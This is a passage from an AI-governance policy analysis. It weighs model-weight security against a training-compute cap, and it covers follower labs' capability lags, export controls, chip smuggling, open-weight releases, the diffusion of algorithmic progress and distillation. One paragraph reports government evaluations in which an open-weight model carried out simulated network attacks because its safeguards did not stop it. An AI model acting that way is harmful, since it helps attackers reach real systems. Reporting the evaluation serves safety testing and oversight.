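| Vet staff, shield buildings, redesign chips | Yes | Mostly no |
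| Forbid a training run | Not normally | Yes |

How many more clusters a cap would cover depends on its level. At 25% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 8×10^21 operations a year, so a run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed limits, would take roughly 127,000 of these chips a year. Few sites are that large, and most of them probably belong to or serve the companies whose weights need protection anyway. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take only about 127 chips a year, and many universities and medium-sized companies have that many. Securing the frontier clusters would therefore be nearly enough to enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but enforcing a cap of 10^24 would also require covering these smaller clusters.

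A company has no reason to mislead the people protecting it from thieves, but it would try to hide a training run from inspectors if it wanted to break a compute cap. Inspectors enforcing a cap would therefore need records that the developer couldn't alter. This differs less from securing weights than it seems, since strong security already assumes that an employee, or even the chief executive, might be the thief. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on frontier development can be verified and independently audited.

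The lack of legal authority is a bigger problem. Export law lets the government restrict who receives a model, but that is different from forbidding an American company to train one at home. A cap on training compute would probably need a new act of Congress. So would a binding security standard for all frontier developers, which the strong form of the substitution requires.

Security is easier than a compute cap mainly at the level companies already have, which doesn't stop the most capable states. SL5 security demands more of a government than a domestic cap in most practical respects, because counting chips and hours is simpler than defeating a billion-dollar spying operation. It is still easier in that developers are more willing to accept it, since they can keep training larger models, and a country can secure its own clusters without foreign cooperation, whereas a worldwide cap would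 require an international agreement.

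## Who else could train a frontier model

The argument's third premise is that few others could soon train a model equal to the leader's. Testing it requires knowing how many developers have the resources and how many months they would need. Whether they would guard their weights or publish them also matters.

### What a developer needs

To train a frontier model, a developer needs chips, electricity, money, data, skilled staff and good methods. Grok 4 has the largest public estimate of training compute, and finishing a training run the size of Grok 4's in 120 days would take about 190,000 H100s working at a quarter of their peak speed. At around 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the chips would draw about 270 megawatts, roughly as much as 200,000 American homes. Buying them with their servers would cost over $7 billion, at an assumed $40,000 per chip. Renting them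 for the run would cost about $1.1 billion, but few suppliers have that many connected chips to spare.

Which of these is hardest to get depends on the developer. The column on China largely follows Anthropic's assessment.

| | Large American companies | Chinese developers | Developers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Available to those who order early | Scarce, because of export controls | Often available, but few have bought enough |
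| Electricity | Slow to obtain | Plentiful | Depends on the country |
| Money | Plentiful for the biggest | Scarcer | Scarce, except with a rich state's backing |
| Data | Available | Available | Mostly public data |
| Skilled staff | Available at very high salaries | Available | Few with frontier experience |
| Methods | Own secrets and published research | Own work and published research | Mostly published research |

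Many Chinese companies now have the skills. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and that the food-delivery company Meituan entered the field only in June 2026. By the end of that month, Meituan's LongCat 2.0 was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Its high use may reflect a low price as much as high capability. But Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips, which can therefore partly substitute for even the scarcest item on the list.

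### Counting the developers

Gul counts only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as frontier companies. Four other American companies (xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia) train their own models and can afford very large clusters. Compute alone has not made them equal to the leaders, since Gul leaves xAI out of the top three even though it trained Grok 4.

Below the frontier, the field is much larger. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, though Grok 4 used about 50 times that much. Gul names 15 Chinese developers and says there are dozens. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, had already noticed in November 2025 that more Chinese companies were reaching the top rank at home and among open-weight developers worldwide. Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so, according to the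 blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

A 2025 survey of about 500 AI supercomputers, by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, found that about 75% of the machines' computing power was in the United States and 15% was in China. The survey covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and much of today's capacity has been added since. It also classified clusters by location, so a cluster in Malaysia used by a Chinese company did not count as Chinese. The five-to-one ratio is therefore only a rough guide to how much computing power each country's developers can use.

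China's AI chips are also spread across many companies. Gul sees this as a strength, because China stays near the frontier even if one or two of them fail. It also limits the size of any single training run, though Beijing could change that by directing chips to one developer. Brundage raised this possibility for DeepSeek in 2025. If ten companies with equal compute pooled their chips, the compute available for one run would rise tenfold without smuggling or better methods. The follower in the earlier example, which had a tenth of the compute it needed, would no longer have to wait 15 months to do the run.

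### How many months behind

The gap in months between the leaders and a follower can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leaders first had a model as good as the follower's current best. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to match the leaders' current best. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace, but the forward-looking gap is longer if the leaders are improving faster. The third premise concerns the forward-looking gap, but most published figures are backward-looking because estimating the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

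The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index and finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by 8 points, or four months, since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. However, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months, not four. Either the frontier has recently risen faster than that, or the open models happened to come out at favourable times.

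CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, when it was the most capable Chinese model the centre had evaluated. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI estimates difficulty and capability from the test results, then converts capability into points. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if GPT-5.5 had a 75% chance of solving some task, DeepSeek's model would have about a 19% chance. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model similar to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

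On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some non-public ones, which are harder to train for. On one of the non-public tests, where a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, the scores were 90% and 96%.

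Three months later Moonshot AI seemed to have closed the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). scaling01 found that K3 was still behind, by about a month and a half on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis' index and about five months on Epoch AI's, which includes hard mathematics. K3 is good at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index.

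scaling01 also made a forecast. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April, had an estimated score of 161 on Epoch AI's index. If Chinese models continued to improve at their usual pace, they would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's release.

The gap between open-weight models and the frontier has narrowed over the longer term. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

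| Measure | Gap in months | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | One score hides differences between skills |
| Open and closed models in 2026 (Edwards and Emberson) | 4 | Sensitive to release dates |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, official US tests (CAISI) | 8 | Covers five technical fields, not everyday use |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's own choice of tests (CAISI) | 2 | The developer chose the tests |
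| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 | Weighted towards what K3 does well |
| Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 | Preliminary score |
| Chinese models matching Mythos Preview (scaling01) | 11, from 9 to 14 | Assumes past trends continue |

Some reports give the gap as a difference in test scores. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%, the lowest on record. When a test has become easy for both countries' models, their scores can be close even if one is many months behind. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's model scored 97% on a mathematics contest where GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but it was still eight months behind overall.

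Gaps in real use are probably larger than the gaps in benchmark scores. scaling01 notes that K3 reasons less efficiently than the American models, and that a country with fewer or older chips can run fewer copies of a model at once. The leading developers may also have better models than the public knows about. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before its release. A developer that uses its newest model for AI research benefits from that extra time.

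These lags suggest that followers are not severely short of compute. In the earlier example, the follower closed a sixfold gap every year. At that rate, a seven-month lag implies a shortfall of just under threefold, and an 11-month lag implies about fivefold. If followers caught up largely through distillation, the shortfall is larger. Either way, the third premise is true only for a matter of months. Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months is longer than nearly every lag in the table.

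### A compute limit under another name

Chinese developers lack chips largely because the US government restricts what they can buy, so the third premise already depends on a compute limit. Brundage acknowledged this when he predicted that American companies would stay ahead, "assuming the US government doesn't back down on export controls". A plan that offers weight security as an alternative to a compute cap, but relies on export controls to keep followers behind, still limits the followers' compute while exempting the leader's.

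Supporters can reply that they want an unequal limit. A cap on everyone would hold back the careful developer along with the careless ones, while export controls give the careful one time to work on safety. Amodei's plan combines controls on China with a slower pace at home for this reason.

The reply is coherent, but it makes the strong form of the argument depend on a lasting shortage of chips abroad as well as on secure weights. It also makes it harder to object that governments can't control compute well enough to enforce a cap, because similar doubts apply to export controls. Restricting chip sales is easier than checking how each owner uses the chips, but it works only if the chips stay where the seller sent them.

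Nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui in China, according to a New York Times investigation in The Straits Times, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia says it followed the rules and will track its chips more closely. At the usual eight chips per server, the servers would hold about 3,200 chips. If those chips performed like H100s running at a quarter of peak speed, they would take about 20 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

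Chinese companies got far more by using chips outside China. The Yeshiva World's *CHIP PIPELINE* (2026) summarises another New York Times investigation, which found that they had gained access to over $4 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips through a network of firms and overseas data centres. At $40,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips. A single developer with all of them could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under eight months.

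The Commerce Department's BIS (2026) issued a rule, effective November 19, 2026, that is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Shipping such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also requires a licence, with an exception for qualifying American buyers.

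Officials first have to find out who owns the company buying the chips. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners.

There are signs that the controls are working. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models but expects this to grow to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Going from six months to 12 would raise the average age of a company's newest model from three months to six, which by itself would add three months to its lag. Z.ai's next large model, due in November, may not appear until 2027, though better defences against distillation are part of the reason. Tencent has also announced a delay (EconoTimes, *Chinese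 AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026). Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months.

A nine-month lag would be modestly longer than the historical average of seven, and it may not last. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing another reason to develop its own. American policy can also change quickly. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, and less than a year later his administration was tightening the rules. Export controls currently seem able to keep Chinese developers some months behind, which gives a leading developer time to prepare but does not stop the capability from spreading.

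### A rival that already has the chips

Export controls do not hold back American competitors. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that can automate AI research and secures its weights perfectly. OpenAI and Google have the chips, staff and money to train an equal model, and Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Within months, all three companies could have the capability without anyone stealing the weights.

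The risk from other developers depends on how careful they are with their weights. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 10% with one developer, 27% with three (1 − 0.9³), and 52% with the seven American companies Gul lists. Thieves can also choose the least secure target, so one careless company may matter more than the number of companies.

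The leading company cannot make its rivals careful by securing its own model. The government could require strong security from every American developer above some level of capability. That would address theft from a rival, but the rival could still misuse its own model or lose control of it. A cap on training compute for all American developers could prevent both, if it took effect before any of them trained such a model.

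An American rival might also publish its model's weights. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta did this with its most advanced models in 2025, without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

### A follower that publishes its weights

Suppose the leader has a capability today and nobody can steal its model. Eight months later, a follower trains an equally capable one. If the follower keeps its weights private and secure, two developers have the capability, but if it publishes them, anyone with enough chips to run the model has it, including criminals and states that could never have trained or stolen it. After publication, the leader's weights are still secure, but protecting them no longer helps stop that capability from spreading.

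Publishing model weights is also irreversible, and licence terms offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but someone allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes anyway. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one possible chokepoint, but a group that needs to run only one copy of the model can do so with very few chips.

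Governments may have little time to respond before a new model's weights are published. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The British and American testing bodies released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. They could describe the model's abilities, but neither had authority over Moonshot, which is based in Beijing.

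Their results were partly reassuring. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. But K3 finished the network attack in one of ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The best open-weight model of the month before, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had averaged 11 steps in the same simulation.

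Moonshot and Z.ai could each match Mythos Preview's overall score around the end of December 2026 if they continued to improve at their recent pace, according to scaling01's projections. The trend for Chinese models as a whole reaches that score in March 2027. These projections predate the November rule on overseas computing, and Chinese models have lagged further behind in hacking than in most other skills, so dangerous hacking ability may arrive later. If a Chinese company publishes a model equal to Mythos Preview in spring 2027, defenders will have had about a year to prepare since Mythos Preview's limited release.

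Export controls may even encourage companies to publish their models. A developer without enough chips to serve many customers can still win users by letting them run its model on their own machines. Moonshot or another Chinese developer might still hold back a model that could design weapons, or the Chinese government might order it to. But the leader's efforts to secure its own weights would not affect that decision, and restraint by most developers is not enough. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release.

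Open-weight models also reduce what a thief gains by stealing weights. There is no point in stealing an American model to do anything K3 can do, because K3 is free. A thief who wants abilities that K3 lacks, such as reliably taking full control of a target, still has to steal a better model or wait for someone to publish one. Current estimates put that wait at between a few months and a year, which is how long weight security can keep those abilities from a thief.

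## How fast algorithmic progress reaches other developers

A follower that is short of chips can make up for it with better training methods, if it can get them. The argument's fourth premise is that knowledge of these methods reaches followers slowly. People often confuse how fast the best methods improve with how long each improvement takes to reach everyone else.

Suppose the best methods become three times as efficient every year and each improvement reaches a follower six months late. The follower's methods then improve at the same rate, six months behind. For the follower in the earlier example, which had a tenth of the compute it needed, this delay would lengthen the wait to train an equal model from 15 months to about 19. A one-year delay would lengthen it to about 23 months. The wait would rise to 40 months only if no further improvements reached the follower. Keeping each method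 secret for a while therefore adds months to a lead but doesn't stop the follower from catching up.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a given capability takes. If a developer needs 10^24 FLOP for something that used to take 3×10^24, its methods have become three times as efficient. To measure this over several years, researchers need each model's training compute, release date and score on a capability test. The data are limited because companies often keep the compute secret and the best models soon get nearly full marks on any test.

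Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, describes two ways to estimate algorithmic progress. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit a statistical model to data on all the models at once. Ho and colleagues did the second in 2024, using 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, and estimated progress of roughly threefold a year, a figure many later writers use. But they assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which Ho now says is clearly false. This assumption implies that improvements spread instantly, so their result can't show how long spreading takes. Ho reports a rebuttal by Parker Whitfill, who argued that the assumption could make the estimate far too high or too low.

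*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much extra compute helps, and attributes the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. It leaves out distilled models, whose developers partly relied on someone else's training run.

The most useful estimate for non-proliferation includes the shortcuts available to followers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty with the 10^24 FLOP cap, measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. This catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can learn from the leader's outputs and know from the start that the goal is achievable.

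| Estimate | Yearly gain in training efficiency | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | About 3× (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3×) | Main phase of training, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4 to 5× (95% intervals from 1 or 2× to 10×) | Based on two LLaMA families, without distilled models |
| MIRI, from the data | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) | Catch-up, 2023–2025, all phases of training |
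| MIRI, overall expectation | 20× (80% interval 2 to 200×) | Catch-up over the following year |
| Ho's best guess | 10× (80% interval 2 to 50×) | All phases of training |

MIRI's data are very noisy. The compute needed fell by a factor of two a year for one level of capability and by a factor of 30,000 for another. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. Without them, the analysis still gave 16× and 44×, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic thought the estimates were too high for other reasons, such as developers increasingly tuning their models to benchmarks, but agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress.

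If catch-up runs at a factor of 20 a year, the follower in the earlier example would need seven to eight months instead of 15. The range of 2 to 200 is too wide to establish how long a lead would last, but even a factor of 2 would not give a leader many years.

### The price of using a model

The cost of getting answers from a model of a given quality has fallen even faster than most estimates of the fall in training cost. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

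Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies compete, so this figure does not measure training efficiency. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to about fivefold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors arrive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses open-weight models and corrects for hardware to isolate the part of the price fall that comes from better algorithms, which it estimates at 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

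A developer can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it. According to an estimate cited in the same paper, cutting the compute for each answer tenfold takes between 10 and 100 times as much training compute. A follower with few chips doesn't have the compute to do this. Lower prices don't help anyone train a new model, though they do help people who want to misuse one they can already download or rent.

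### Gains that grow with scale

Some methods save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training networks with up to 29 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Kimi K3. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. They also removed later refinements from the Transformer to see how much each had contributed.

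Most of the refinements gave a small gain that was the same at every scale, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3×10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimated that methods had become about 3,400 times as efficient since 2012. Nearly all of that gain came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In very small runs, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

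The evidence is suggestive but limited. Ho points out that the experiments are about 100,000 times smaller than the runs the team applied their results to. The experiments also left out methods introduced after 2023, including training models to reason, and better training data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of recent progress.

If the finding holds, it disadvantages a university but not a well-funded follower. The Transformer and the rule for balancing model size and training data are public, so DeepSeek and Moonshot have had them as long as everyone else. A follower trying to match the leader's current model also gets the full saving at that level of capability. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts such methods as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress will not work without also limiting compute. A developer that already has the main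 ideas can get more out of them just by training larger models.

Scale makes a bigger difference to who discovers new methods. An idea that would save a lot of compute in a large run may look unimpressive in a small test, so a developer without much compute may discard it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Followers are therefore less likely to find such methods independently, which also makes a leak more valuable to them.

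### How methods spread

Followers can learn a method from a publication, a new employee, conversation with researchers elsewhere, a spy, or close study of a released product. They can also discover it themselves, often after another company has shown that the result is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

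California, where many American AI companies are based, generally doesn't let employers forbid staff to join a competitor, so staff moves are hard to stop. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but the richest companies can also hire the best people from everywhere else. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices. Leading companies also read what the companies behind them publish, and can apply it with more chips.

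For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Even a follower that learned a method on the day of a model's release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to find out what works. Followers may therefore stay months behind the frontier, but they can still reach every dangerous capability eventually.

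### From o1 to R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. o1-preview was much better at mathematics and coding than earlier models, and it improved further when it had longer to think. OpenAI announced the general approach but kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

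Other developers had earlier work to build on. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that by the middle of 2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more time to think. DeepSeek also started with a good model. Its V3, released in December 2024, scored 94.1 on the paper's combined measure of older benchmarks, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

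DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, just over four months after o1-preview. Brundage describes its approach as similar to the one OpenAI had demonstrated. DeepSeek gave the model problems whose answers a program could check and rewarded it for correct ones, and the model learned to write longer and more useful chains of reasoning. An experimental version called R1-Zero learned to do this even without first training on worked examples of reasoning.

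DeepSeek published R1's weights with a paper that explained the training and described two methods that had failed. It also released smaller models trained on R1's answers. A method that OpenAI had tried to keep secret was now available to anyone who could read the paper and pay for the training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that almost every frontier AI company had replicated o1's approach by July 2025.

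Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 scored 12 points below o1 on their benchmarks, and that DeepSeek closed the gap with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. By then OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were further ahead. DeepSeek took about four months to get the method into usable form and about twice as long to match the capability.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10^24 FLOP to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as much. For a follower with a tenth of the necessary compute, the earlier formula gives a wait of 15 months. DeepSeek was faster because it had already caught up with GPT-4o, the model on which OpenAI probably built o1, and needed to add only one new step. A company that has kept up with everything before a breakthrough can copy it quickly.

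Brundage had seen no conclusive proof that DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's answers. Either way, DeepSeek did not need o1's weights, so better weight security at OpenAI would have made no difference. Keeping o1 inside the company might have made one, because competitors learned from its release which line of research to pursue.

Later followers have caught up faster. Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks for AI agents after 4.8 months, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each era of AI development, but the trend is based on three eras whose starting points they chose in hindsight. They still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

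### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

A useful method may fit on a few pages. Limiting outgoing data to one megabit per second would delay a thief copying Kimi K3's weights for months, but a 2,000-word description of a method would get out in a tenth of a second. Brundage points out that people can keep a secret in their heads, so an employee doesn't need the network to take a method elsewhere.

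Many employees also have to know the methods, since a researcher can't improve a training recipe without knowing what it is. A company can divide its staff into groups that each know only part of the recipe, but then fewer people work on each problem.

The law is most useful when someone copies files. American prosecutors could convict Linwei Ding because he had taken documents from Google. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly copying confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. Someone who takes only what they remember leaves much less evidence. If a competitor later uses the same method, the developer may not be able to tell whether it came from a former employee or from the competitor's own research.

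Some knowledge is easier to protect. Ho thinks better data may account for most algorithmic progress, and a developer can guard a large dataset in much the same way as weights. A competitor that learns how the developer filtered its data still has to do the filtering. But it can also buy training data from suppliers such as Surge AI, which had revenue of more than $1 billion.

Bowman's *The Checklist* argues that protecting algorithmic secrets is worth significant investment during the preparation period, "if only as practice" for later. Greenblatt took this to assume, in effect, that competent attackers will eventually steal the company's current secrets. He guessed that this was the right approach for Anthropic at the time, but called it scary. The approach makes sense if current methods will soon be out of date and the methods that matter are still to come. Anthropic has since said that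 it has met its threshold for automated AI research, so the time for practice may be over.

Governments could also require developers to keep new methods secret. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor regulating large AI companies instead of individual models, and mention that such regulation could cover how companies handle new algorithmic secrets. Rules that apply only to finished models would come too late to keep a method secret, since researchers know it before they have trained a frontier model with it.

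### When AI does the research

AI systems that improve training methods could lengthen or shorten the leader's advantage. The best evidence of their present effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

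Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

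When the leader speeds up, the effect on its lead time depends on whether followers speed up too. Suppose a follower is seven months behind a leader that would reach some dangerous capability in 12 months at its old pace.

| Who doubles their pace | Leader gets there after | Follower gets there after | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 months | 19 months | 7 months |
| Only the leader | 6 months | 19 months | 13 months |
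| The leader now, the follower six months later | 6 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Both now | 6 months | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |

If only the leader has AI that can do this research, its lead almost doubles. If both have it, the lead halves, because the follower makes the same progress in half the time. Followers have usually obtained comparable models several months after the leader. Something close to this will probably happen again, in which case the lead would hardly change. But all developers would reach the capability sooner, leaving the world less time to prepare.

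Compute could favour the leader, because a company with more chips can run more automated researchers and more experiments. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to grow within a few years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that better algorithms may bring large advances only when a developer has enough training compute to use them. A follower with a good automated researcher but few chips could have many ideas that it can't test or apply.

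Followers would still have the advantage of knowing that what they are looking for exists. An AI system could read everything a leader has published, study how the leader's product behaves and test many possible explanations at once. Moonshot, or anyone else with enough chips, can already use an open-weight model for this. Followers would be fastest to rediscover methods that can be shown to work in small experiments, as reasoning largely was at DeepSeek, and slowest to rediscover those that work only at great scale.

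Automation might also make secrets easier to keep. If AI systems discover a method and apply it inside a closed cluster, few employees need to know how it works, and the measures that protect the weights would protect the method too. But a model trained on its developer's internal code and research notes might contain many of the company's secrets, so anyone who stole the weights would get those secrets too.

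Anthropic already tries to keep information about its research from competitors. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are reasonable if methods spread as easily as the case of R1 suggests, but they also prevent the public from checking most of the evidence for how fast the company is progressing.

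## Distillation: learning from a model's answers

Anthropic redacts reports about its research but sells access to the models that come out of it. Each answer reveals a little about how the model solves problems, and someone who collects millions of answers can train another model to solve problems in a similar way. The fourth premise, that the knowledge needed to train an equal model spreads slowly, can therefore be false even if a developer keeps its methods secret.

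### How distillation works

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for models that recognised images and speech, as Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). The researchers trained a small "student" model on the full set of probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigned to each picture, such as 70% dog and 25% wolf, because the student learned more from these than from the label "dog" alone. Customers of commercial language models mostly see only text, so developers trying to catch up now use the teacher to write training data instead. Distillation is often legitimate. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones.

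A follower distilling a competitor's model usually starts with a base model it has trained itself, called the student. It assembles a large set of tasks, such as programming problems, and sends them to the competitor's model, the teacher. It discards the bad answers, for example by running the code to check that it works, and trains the student to predict the good ones token by token. It may then let the student attempt new tasks and reward the attempts the teacher scores highly. According to Computer Weekly, OpenAI told Congress in February 2026 that Chinese companies were using such pipelines, which combine data generation, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences.

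Learning from the answers takes far less compute than training the base model. A common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 1.8×10^25 FLOP. Training it further on 16 million of the teacher's answers, at an assumed 2,000 tokens each, takes about 1.9×10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth as much. A thousand H100s at a quarter of their peak speed would finish this further training in less than a day.

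The student still needs the first 30 trillion tokens to learn language, facts and programming. The teacher's answers mostly show it how to use what it already knows. A weak base model may pick up the layout and confident tone of good solutions without being able to solve new problems. Toner says distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training but not take a whole model. A follower with very few chips therefore can't reach the frontier through distillation, while a company such as Moonshot or DeepSeek, which already has a strong base model, can benefit a great deal.

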